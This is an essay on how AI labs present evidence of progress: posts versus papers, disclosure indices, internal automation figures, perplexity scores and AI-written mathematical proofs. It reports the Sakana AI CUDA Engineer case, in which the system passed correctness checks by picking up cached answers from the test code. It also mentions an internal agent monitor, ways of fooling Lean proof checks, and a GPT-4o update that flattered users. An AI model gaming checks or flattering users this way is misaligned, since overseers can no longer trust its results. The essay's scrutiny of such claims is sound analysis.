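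Anthropic deserves credit for giving both estimates. But the analyst had to read the models' scores off the chart by eye, getting about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, which came two months later. At 67.4 points a year, the gap should have been about 11 points rather than 8. The analyst wondered whether reading the chart by eye had caused the discrepancy, which a table of the scores would have resolved.

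OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 passes some of the tests and fails others. OpenAI listed the model's results on many exams and described how it scored them. It included poor results, such as a rating below the fifth percentile on the programming-contest site Codeforces. But it did not explain how it had built the model. It therefore makes more sense to apply the tests to each claim than to the whole document.

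### Why labs moved to posts

Posts are quick to write and publish. In *Reflections on blogging*, Reiter (2025) compares a blog post with the workshop paper he made from it in 2019. The post took a few hours and got 1,078 views, while the paper took about two weeks and got 53 citations. He decided that turning posts into papers wasn't worth his time.

A lab probably minds the delay of peer review more than the effort. According to an essay on a Bucknell University website, peer review takes 6 to 18 months in a field that moves in weeks. After 18 months, a lab may well have replaced the model it was writing about. The essay also notes that the top conferences accept at most 20–25% of submissions, and that many of the most-cited papers in AI are technical reports that industrial labs never intended for peer review.

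A post also lets a lab publish on the day of a product launch, without a reviewer asking for a missing experiment or the size of the model. This freedom is valuable to competing labs because rivals often want the same details a reviewer would ask for.

Authors are also more willing to give opinions in a post than in a paper. In *Blog Posts and Research Papers*, Irpan (2018) explains that he published a piece as a post because he felt that posts encourage people to state opinions, whereas papers encourage them to state truths. Labs mix the two freely, and readers can give an opinion more weight because it follows a measurement.

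Avijit Ghosh, a researcher at Hugging Face, calls the move to posts "blogification". He thinks whether a lab releases its code, data and weights matters more than whether it publishes in a journal or on a blog.

A lab can also get its posts reviewed. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the leading AI conferences, runs a track for blog posts, and reviewers decide which ones to accept. The posts on the ICLR Blogposts site for 2025 range from opinion to engineering. "Do not write that jailbreak paper" urges researchers to reconsider how they study attacks on language models. Another post presents a compression method that removed 46.42% of the weights from one part of a speech-recognition model without retraining it.

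### The AI CUDA Engineer

A case from February 2025 supports Ghosh's view. Sakana AI, a startup in Tokyo, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors. Sakana claimed that its kernels often ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions. Speedups that large, if real, would have made AI much cheaper to train and run.

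Sakana published the kernels along with the announcement and a paper, so outsiders could run them. They started at once, and one user found that a supposedly much faster kernel was about three times slower. Others traced the problem to Sakana's testing code, which ran the standard version first and left the correct answer in the computer's memory. A kernel could pick up that answer without calculating anything, pass the correctness check, and finish in almost no time. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way to cheat, apologised, and said it would revise the paper.

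The announcement would have done well on most of the tests for a technical post, since Sakana described its method and results in detail. Peer reviewers might easily have missed the flaw, but users found it within days because they had the code.

If Sakana had published only the text, its claim could have stood for much longer. When nobody has found a mistake in a post from a more secretive lab, the reason may be that outsiders couldn't check it.

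### What model documents leave out

OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper gave the number of weights (175 billion) and a breakdown of the training data. The GPT-4 technical report omitted both, along with the hardware, the amount of computing power and the training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons.

Many researchers complained at the time, but OpenAI's rivals have since adopted much the same policy. The documents have become longer, however. Anthropic's 244 pages on Mythos Preview deal mostly with how the model behaves and what harm it could do, and they give far more information on those subjects than anything OpenAI published in 2023. Labs still disclose little about how they build their leading models, though DeepSeek is an exception. Its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of weights (671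 billion), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of words) and the hours of processor time. DeepSeek did not release the text itself.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as the wages of the people who prepare their data. The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024, and fell to about 40 in 2025 (the project's website gives 41). IBM scored highest. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe the latest edition, from December 2025, in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

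The drop is less dramatic than it looks, because Stanford CRFM made several indicators harder to satisfy in 2025 and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. Part of the earlier rise may also come from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information, but for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* they asked companies to report on themselves. In 2025 they used both methods. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted reports, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, and six for which the researchers wrote the report themselves, including Anthropic. Nobody can separate these effects from a real increase in secrecy. Still, an average near 40 means that a typical company didn't disclose most of the information the index covers.

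Labs also leave out evidence for their own arguments. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument using material that Anthropic had not made public, and concluded that the report did not adequately support it, though METR did not show that the risk was high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic had relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests and a staff survey.

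### OpenAI's research intern

Some of the most important evidence about progress exists only inside the labs. Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Both Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish measurements of this during 2026.

In *Research acceleration*, posted on September 6, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

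OpenAI's evidence consists largely of usage figures. By mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day at customer prices. For every workday of human labour, the research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent labour. OpenAI counts a workday as eight hours, so 3.1 workdays come to 24.8 hours, about what a single agent would log by running day and night. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, rather than how many people they could replace.

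The success rates are more informative. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, and the rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. This does not refute the claim, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, but those tasks were also much shorter than "a few days".

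OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using a taxonomy of research work from Epoch AI. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (Ho, 2026) presents this taxonomy as a new way to track automation. High-level planning made up only a very small fraction of the output. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power, so the agents can't account for all of the increase.

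Outsiders can test this ability in OpenAI's released models by giving its public agents a research task of similar length, but they can't confirm the usage figures or success rates. OpenAI also defined "research intern" itself and decided that it had built one.

### How much research Claude "leads"

Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its main figure was the 26% of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", up from less than 1% in February.

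The figure comes from a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages to rate the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

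Anthropic's own models rated the work, and a lenient rater could move many tasks from AL3 to AL4 because there is no sharp line between "close direction" and "supervision". If the same model rated both months in the same way, the rise would still be informative even if the level was unreliable. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

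The share of work that AI leads can also rise without AI taking over anything that people used to do. For example, AI might lead one of a team's 100 tasks. If AI then makes 34 small extra tasks easy enough to be worth doing, and leads all of them, it leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, while people still lead the other 99. Whether this happened at Anthropic depends on how the index weighs large and small tasks.

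Similar doubts apply to an earlier figure from Anthropic, that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to work out what this implies about research output. Suppose coding takes up a fraction *f* of a researcher's time and AI makes it *s* times as fast. If every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and of other work, output rises by a factor of:

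1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If *f* is one half, even infinitely fast coding only doubles the output, and the amount of code doubles with it. An eightfold rise in code therefore means one of the assumptions is wrong. AI may have sped up the other work too, which would mean much faster research. Or staff may be producing code they would not have bothered to write before, in which case research might have sped up very little.

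In the same post, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its busiest internal platform. A monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. An outsider can't tell whether the rate is low because the agents behaved well or because the monitor missed bad decisions.

Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm any of these figures when they came out. The company said it would let evaluators from several independent organisations monitor the same measurements, which would allow outside confirmation if the evaluators can publish what they find.

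### METR inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR, an outside group, had access to Anthropic's data on training and on unreleased models and interviewed its staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called this number very uncertain.

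The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports the measurement behind the estimate. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, and the one for Haiku 5.5 at about 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

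Anthropic's public account understated its progress, although people usually suspect labs of exaggerating. The company had reason to report fast progress, which investors like, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also had reason to report slower progress, because its own safety policy treats a "dramatic acceleration" as a threshold, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed it. Leaving out the newest models was enough to understate the progress, even if nobody meant to.

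METR's access also helps with an older dispute over productivity. Anthropic had reported that Mythos made its staff about four times as productive, but estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted both claims. It guessed that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough to double progress. By October, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model put their own gain at around 12 times, and METR put overall progress at about double. METR called the staff polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. If staff also overrated their gains, which seems likely, Redwood's guess looks closer than Anthropic's.

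The report has serious limits. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Infobae also reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

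Readers still cannot check the numbers themselves, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement because METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although it accepts free use of the companies' models.

### "Perplexity and Intelligence"

Later in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that gives perplexity scores for the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Labs usually keep these scores secret. A base model is a model that has been pretrained to predict a vast body of text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into a product.

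The scores are log-perplexities. The lab takes text that it kept out of training, records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. A perfect predictor would score 0. Assuming natural logarithms, one can convert each score to a typical (geometric mean) probability for the right token.

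| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki considers this the best single guide to the pace of AI, and he wants labs to agree on scores they will not go beyond until they can monitor their models better. PYMNTS notes in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that he did not name a first limit or a date.

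The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki says OpenAI relies on this number most. The GPT-4 technical report had already plotted losses on data from OpenAI's internal codebase, but it gave computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, which hid the real amount.

Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of perplexity. It doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows how low the score could go, because some of the text is impossible to predict. The measure also leaves out everything a lab does after pretraining, including the training that teaches models to reason step by step.

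This last omission is important. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over those years, OpenAI's models went from writing passable essays to solving hard problems in mathematics and programming. Anyone relying on this measure in late 2025 would have thought that OpenAI had stopped making progress.

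The scores then improved steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. He also connects particular scores with particular abilities, but concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Zvi doubts that the lower perplexity caused the jump in mathematics, since almost everything about the models was improving at once. The forecast for 0.68–0.70 is hard to test because Pachocki does not know what the new abilities will be.

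Scores per token are also hard to compare between models that use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 900 for both. If one model's tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's cuts it into 900, the first model scores 0.90 and the second scores 1.00, which looks worse. Dividing by the number of bytes in the file instead would remove the difference. OpenAI changed tokenizers with GPT-4o, and Zvi relays a concern that the scores in the chart may not be adjusted for this. If they aren't, and the new tokenizer cuts code into fewer tokens, the chart understates progress since GPT-4.

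Microsoft soon showed that another company could use the measure. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on the same text with the same tokenizer and reported a score of 0.819. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, placed this in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This was not an independent check of OpenAI's published scores, because Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI and tested only its own model. An independent check would still require access to OpenAI's base models.

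## Results announced from unreleased models

Outsiders can check a published mathematical proof without access to the model that wrote it, which they can't do with a perplexity score. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic announced some of their most impressive results of 2025 and 2026 by publishing proofs from unreleased models.

### Checking a proof without trusting its author

A proof is a chain of steps from accepted assumptions to a conclusion. Readers can test each step themselves, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why. In most other sciences, readers have to trust other people's measurements.

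In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's top model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim in algebraic geometry, according to the Hindustan Times article *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. A counterexample is a single case in which a claim fails, so anyone who knows the algebra can work through it with very little reading.

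Long proofs are much harder to check, because human referees get tired and miss things. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check them. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the famous problem, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out. Small differences in definitions can change what a statement means. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and the rule (a − b) + b = a is false when a is 3 and b is 5. A proof that passes can also mislead because its author left a step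 unfinished or slipped in an extra assumption.

Some authors may cheat. In a Lean Zulip chat (2025), one user recalled that when somebody proposed a blockchain for verified Lean proofs, others immediately found many ways to fool it. Another participant wanted people to test Comparator, a tool that compares a finished proof with a trusted statement of the theorem, before anyone needed it, and that need arose less than a year later.

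### What a correct proof leaves open

Even if the proof and the statement are both right, someone who wants to know how capable the model is still has to ask:

- How many other problems did it fail to solve?
- What did the attempts cost, including the failures?
- How much did people help, for instance by suggesting an approach or combining drafts?
- Had somebody already solved the problem?
- Can the model do comparable work outside mathematics?

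Ten published proofs might look exactly the same whether the model solved ten of the 100 hard problems it tried or ten of 4,000.

Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra. The company said that there had been no progress on the main result for any of the problems for at least a decade, and that each solution had cost less than $2,000 at the prices of an existing model. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution. The $2,000 figure is right if OpenAI tried only those ten problems, but if it tried a thousand at the same price, each result cost closer to $200,000.

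OpenAI was clearer about human help. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean code, but that the mathematical arguments came from the model.

Selecting which results to announce doesn't make the proofs less correct. Nobody proves a decade-old conjecture by a lucky guess, so even one success shows that the model can sometimes do it, though it is weak evidence of how often.

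Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI. During training, a computer can check a model's proofs and reward correct ones, so developers don't have to pay an expert to grade each attempt. Few other kinds of work can be checked this easily, and progress in mathematics may well be faster than progress elsewhere.

### The 2025 Olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, scoring 35 out of 42 points. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the model worked without tools in two sessions of four and a half hours, and OpenAI published the model's full solutions online.

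In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, as graded by three former Olympiad medallists. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, graded by the Olympiad's own coordinators. The threshold for gold was exactly 35, so one lost point would have turned either result into silver. Official grading therefore made DeepMind's claim better supported at first, although anyone could regrade OpenAI's solutions.

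The Olympiad's organisers said they could confirm that the proofs were correct, but not how much computing power or human help had gone into them. The critic Gary Marcus asked OpenAI about the cost per problem and whether the ability carried over to other sciences, and The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reported that the company had not disclosed those details. Jerry Tworek, a researcher at OpenAI, said the same training system was used for ChatGPT's agent and for a model that came second in a programming contest. This is some evidence that the system works on other kinds of tasks, though it comes from the company itself.

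A contest at least has a fixed set of new problems, and readers knew that both systems had failed to solve the sixth. But they couldn't tell whether either lab would have announced its result if its system had earned only a bronze medal.

OpenAI said it had no plans to release the model for several months, though Tworek thought a release by the end of the year was possible. Google gave subscribers a version of Deep Think on August 1, but it was a faster variant that reached only bronze level in Google's own tests. The gold-level version went to a small group of mathematicians, so a subscriber who tried to repeat the result would have been testing a different system.

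### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, runs a website that tracks the many unsolved problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, and Weil deleted the post.

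Finding a forgotten paper is useful to a mathematician, but it isn't the same as solving the problem. Catching the mistake took somebody who knew the problems and their literature. Public access to GPT-5 hadn't prevented it, and Lean would not have caught it.

A later OpenAI claim was better supported. Smithsonian Magazine lists an internal OpenAI model's solution to a 1946 Erdős problem among the decades-old problems that AI helped solve in 2026.

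### Navier–Stokes

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a singularity in a fluid that starts at rest while a smooth outside force acts on it. The official version of the problem allows such a force.

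OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the work in unusual detail. About 10,000 agents worked at once and reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

OpenAI's staff steered the agents throughout. They told some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. After nearly 100 agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the best ideas from one group to another. The head of a large research team does roughly the same work, and a single agent with a single prompt might not have reached the same result.

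OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that these would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. The 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

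It is harder to establish whether the agents started from scratch. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent almost a year on related problems, using Claude and Codex. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and later realised the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster's work. Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair published it, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

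OpenAI's Euler result needs no external force, whereas the pair's does, so simple copying is unlikely. But even a rumour that somebody has succeeded is valuable, because it helps a lab decide where to spend its millions. An outsider would need the training data to determine whether the pair's work influenced OpenAI's result in other ways.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but made its own judgment subject to further scrutiny. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans."

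In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the written proof. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The theorem therefore has stronger support than the written proof, because the machine check covers only the code. Mathematicians still have to establish whether the written proof is also correct.

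### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, again from an unreleased model. They form 372 families, each of which may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Some address famous questions, including a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

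OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average published result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but this isn't a true success rate, because OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish and a family may not correspond to a single problem.

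It is also unclear who chose the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they suspected the model had posed some of the questions itself. The questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the 4,000 problems may include many that the model picked because they looked solvable, and a 9% rate would mean much less than it would on problems picked by mathematicians.

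OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. This would be a great advance on 10,000 agents and constant steering. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem, although its advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose prompts and computing power. A prompt could contain only the question or a detailed plan for solving it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to "treat any claims about one-shotting problems with a single agent as unverified" until others can use the model and replicate the results.

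The number of research manuscripts is good evidence that the model did most of the work. No plausible group of staff could have secretly written several hundred of them, in so many fields, within weeks of the model's first training.

Checking has gone less well for the 722 manuscripts than for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day of their release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported that a sign error had invalidated one argument and affected two related papers, and that the company revised 14 other manuscripts. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, which is a minimum because the number of errors found depends on how many manuscripts people read.

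By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable, but he worries about the proofs that no machine has checked. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. This makes errors harder to find, since experts have to be willing to read a paper first. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes that even a flawless Lean proof can't show that a result is new or important.

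Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Those failures would show the limits of its ability.

Later in October OpenAI announced three more results and released the model's output for two of them. The third concerned Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics and is the subject of another Millennium problem. OpenAI said that its model had proved the theory exists in the mathematical sense, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee sensibly wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then outsiders can't check the proof, so the claim deserves no more weight than any other announcement.

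### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the non-trivial zeros of the function now called the Riemann zeta function have a real part of 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread along the number line, and mathematicians assume that Riemann was right in much of number theory.

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note saying he believed he had found a proof while working with Claude. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Alpöge used an unreleased "research" version of Claude. He included about 17 million lines of Lean code with the note, but no written proof. Claude's attempt to put the argument into words ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge considered unreadable.

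A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they had run the code through several independent checkers, two of which are formally proven to reject false arguments. They also checked an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

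The statement was easier to check because Mathlib already had a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described well before Alpöge's announcement. His theorem matches Mathlib's definition exactly. The main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The code also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function, though not for every function of this kind.

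Sutherland ran his own checks and published a log. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that the completed checks had found no errors as of November 22, though a few extra procedures were still running, including another pass of the full export through Lean's own kernel. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told *The New York Times* that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" the proof was right, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

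The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. In late November 2026, the code had passed every completed check, but mathematicians had not yet worked through the argument or generally accepted it.

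If the proof stands, every non-trivial zero of the zeta function has a real part of 1/2. It would then follow that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, which is one of the claims OpenAI's model made in October. OpenAI's proof of that claim could still be wrong.

The certificate doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge, who had wanted to solve this problem since childhood, started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. He says he found a substitute for a technique that fails for whole numbers. He credits Claude with the crucial later steps and admits he is not yet an expert in them. He has not disclosed his prompts or how much computing power he used.

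In at least one earlier recorded attempt, Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis itself but found a smaller result about the zeta function, which Anthropic published. A world-class number theorist working with an unreleased model can apparently do what neither had managed alone. The 17 million lines don't show whether Claude could have done it for an ordinary user.

### Tests that count the failures

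OpenAI took a more informative approach in February 2026 with First Proof, a challenge made up of ten research-level problems set by experts. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten problems and sharing its attempts. Outsiders could read those attempts, although they couldn't use this model either.

In Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test, from September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attempted 68 open Erdős problems, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours for each. It solved two.

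| Results | Problems tried | Successes | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten proofs (August) | Not disclosed | 10 | Under $2,000 per success |
| OpenAI's manuscripts (October) | About 4,000 | 372 families, chosen by OpenAI | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per published result, on average |
| FrontierMath Erdős (September) | 68 | 2 | $300 or 72 hours per problem |

Two solutions in 68 attempts is a success rate of 2.9%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 10%. If every attempt had reached the full spending limit, the total would have been $20,400, or $10,200 per solution.

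The August proofs came from an internal version of Astra. The Epoch result suggests that Astra usually fails to solve a decade-old problem, although the problems were different and the budget was much smaller. Someone who had read only about the August proofs might have thought that it could usually solve one for $2,000.

Because of its low budget, the test would have missed the Navier–Stokes result, on which OpenAI spent millions of dollars, and it can't show the most a lab could achieve with its best model and people. A selected success is better evidence of that. But the test estimates how likely a model is, at a known price, to solve a problem someone else chose, which is closer to a measure of general ability. Epoch can also give the 66 remaining problems to the next model under the same limits, and a rise from two solutions to twenty would be hard to attribute to anything but progress.

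## APIs and web products

Epoch AI could choose the problems for its Erdős test because it had access to Astra before the release. Once a lab opens a model to customers, they can also test it on problems they choose, either through an API or through a web product such as ChatGPT. Phone and desktop apps work much like the website. The API and the web product can give quite different answers, even when the lab uses the same name for the model behind them.

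### What users can control

Each request to an API contains some text, the name of a model and a few settings. Companies use APIs to build their own products. Researchers use them to run benchmarks, because a short script can send a model thousands of questions overnight. Web products are for people who want to type a question and read the answer.

| | API | Web product |
|---|---|---|
| Usual users | Programmers, companies, researchers | The general public, office workers |
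| Settings | Model, instructions, length of reply, often how long the model reasons | Usually a short menu of models or modes |
| Model version | Often a dated version that stays the same until the provider retires it | Whatever the provider is running that day |
| Added software | Mostly what the customer builds or switches on | Hidden instructions, memory, web search, other tools, safety filters |

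If a paper names the dated model version it tested through an API, other researchers can send that version the same questions months later. The model in a web product may change in the meantime. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, users complained that it had started to flatter them excessively, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. After that, the public could no longer repeat tests run on the updated model.

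A web product can make a lab's best model look better or worse than it is. Web search lets the model look up facts it never learned, while a lab may give free users a smaller model to save money. A screenshot of a silly mistake from a free account is therefore weak evidence about the lab's best system.

Even the model's name can mislead. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a personal wiki, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 declines some high-risk questions about cybersecurity and the life sciences and hands others to a Claude Opus model. If that is right, somebody who tests Fable on hard security problems may partly be measuring Opus. (Companies that host open-weight models sometimes alter them too.)

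### Limited releases

A lab can also release a model to only some customers. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public.

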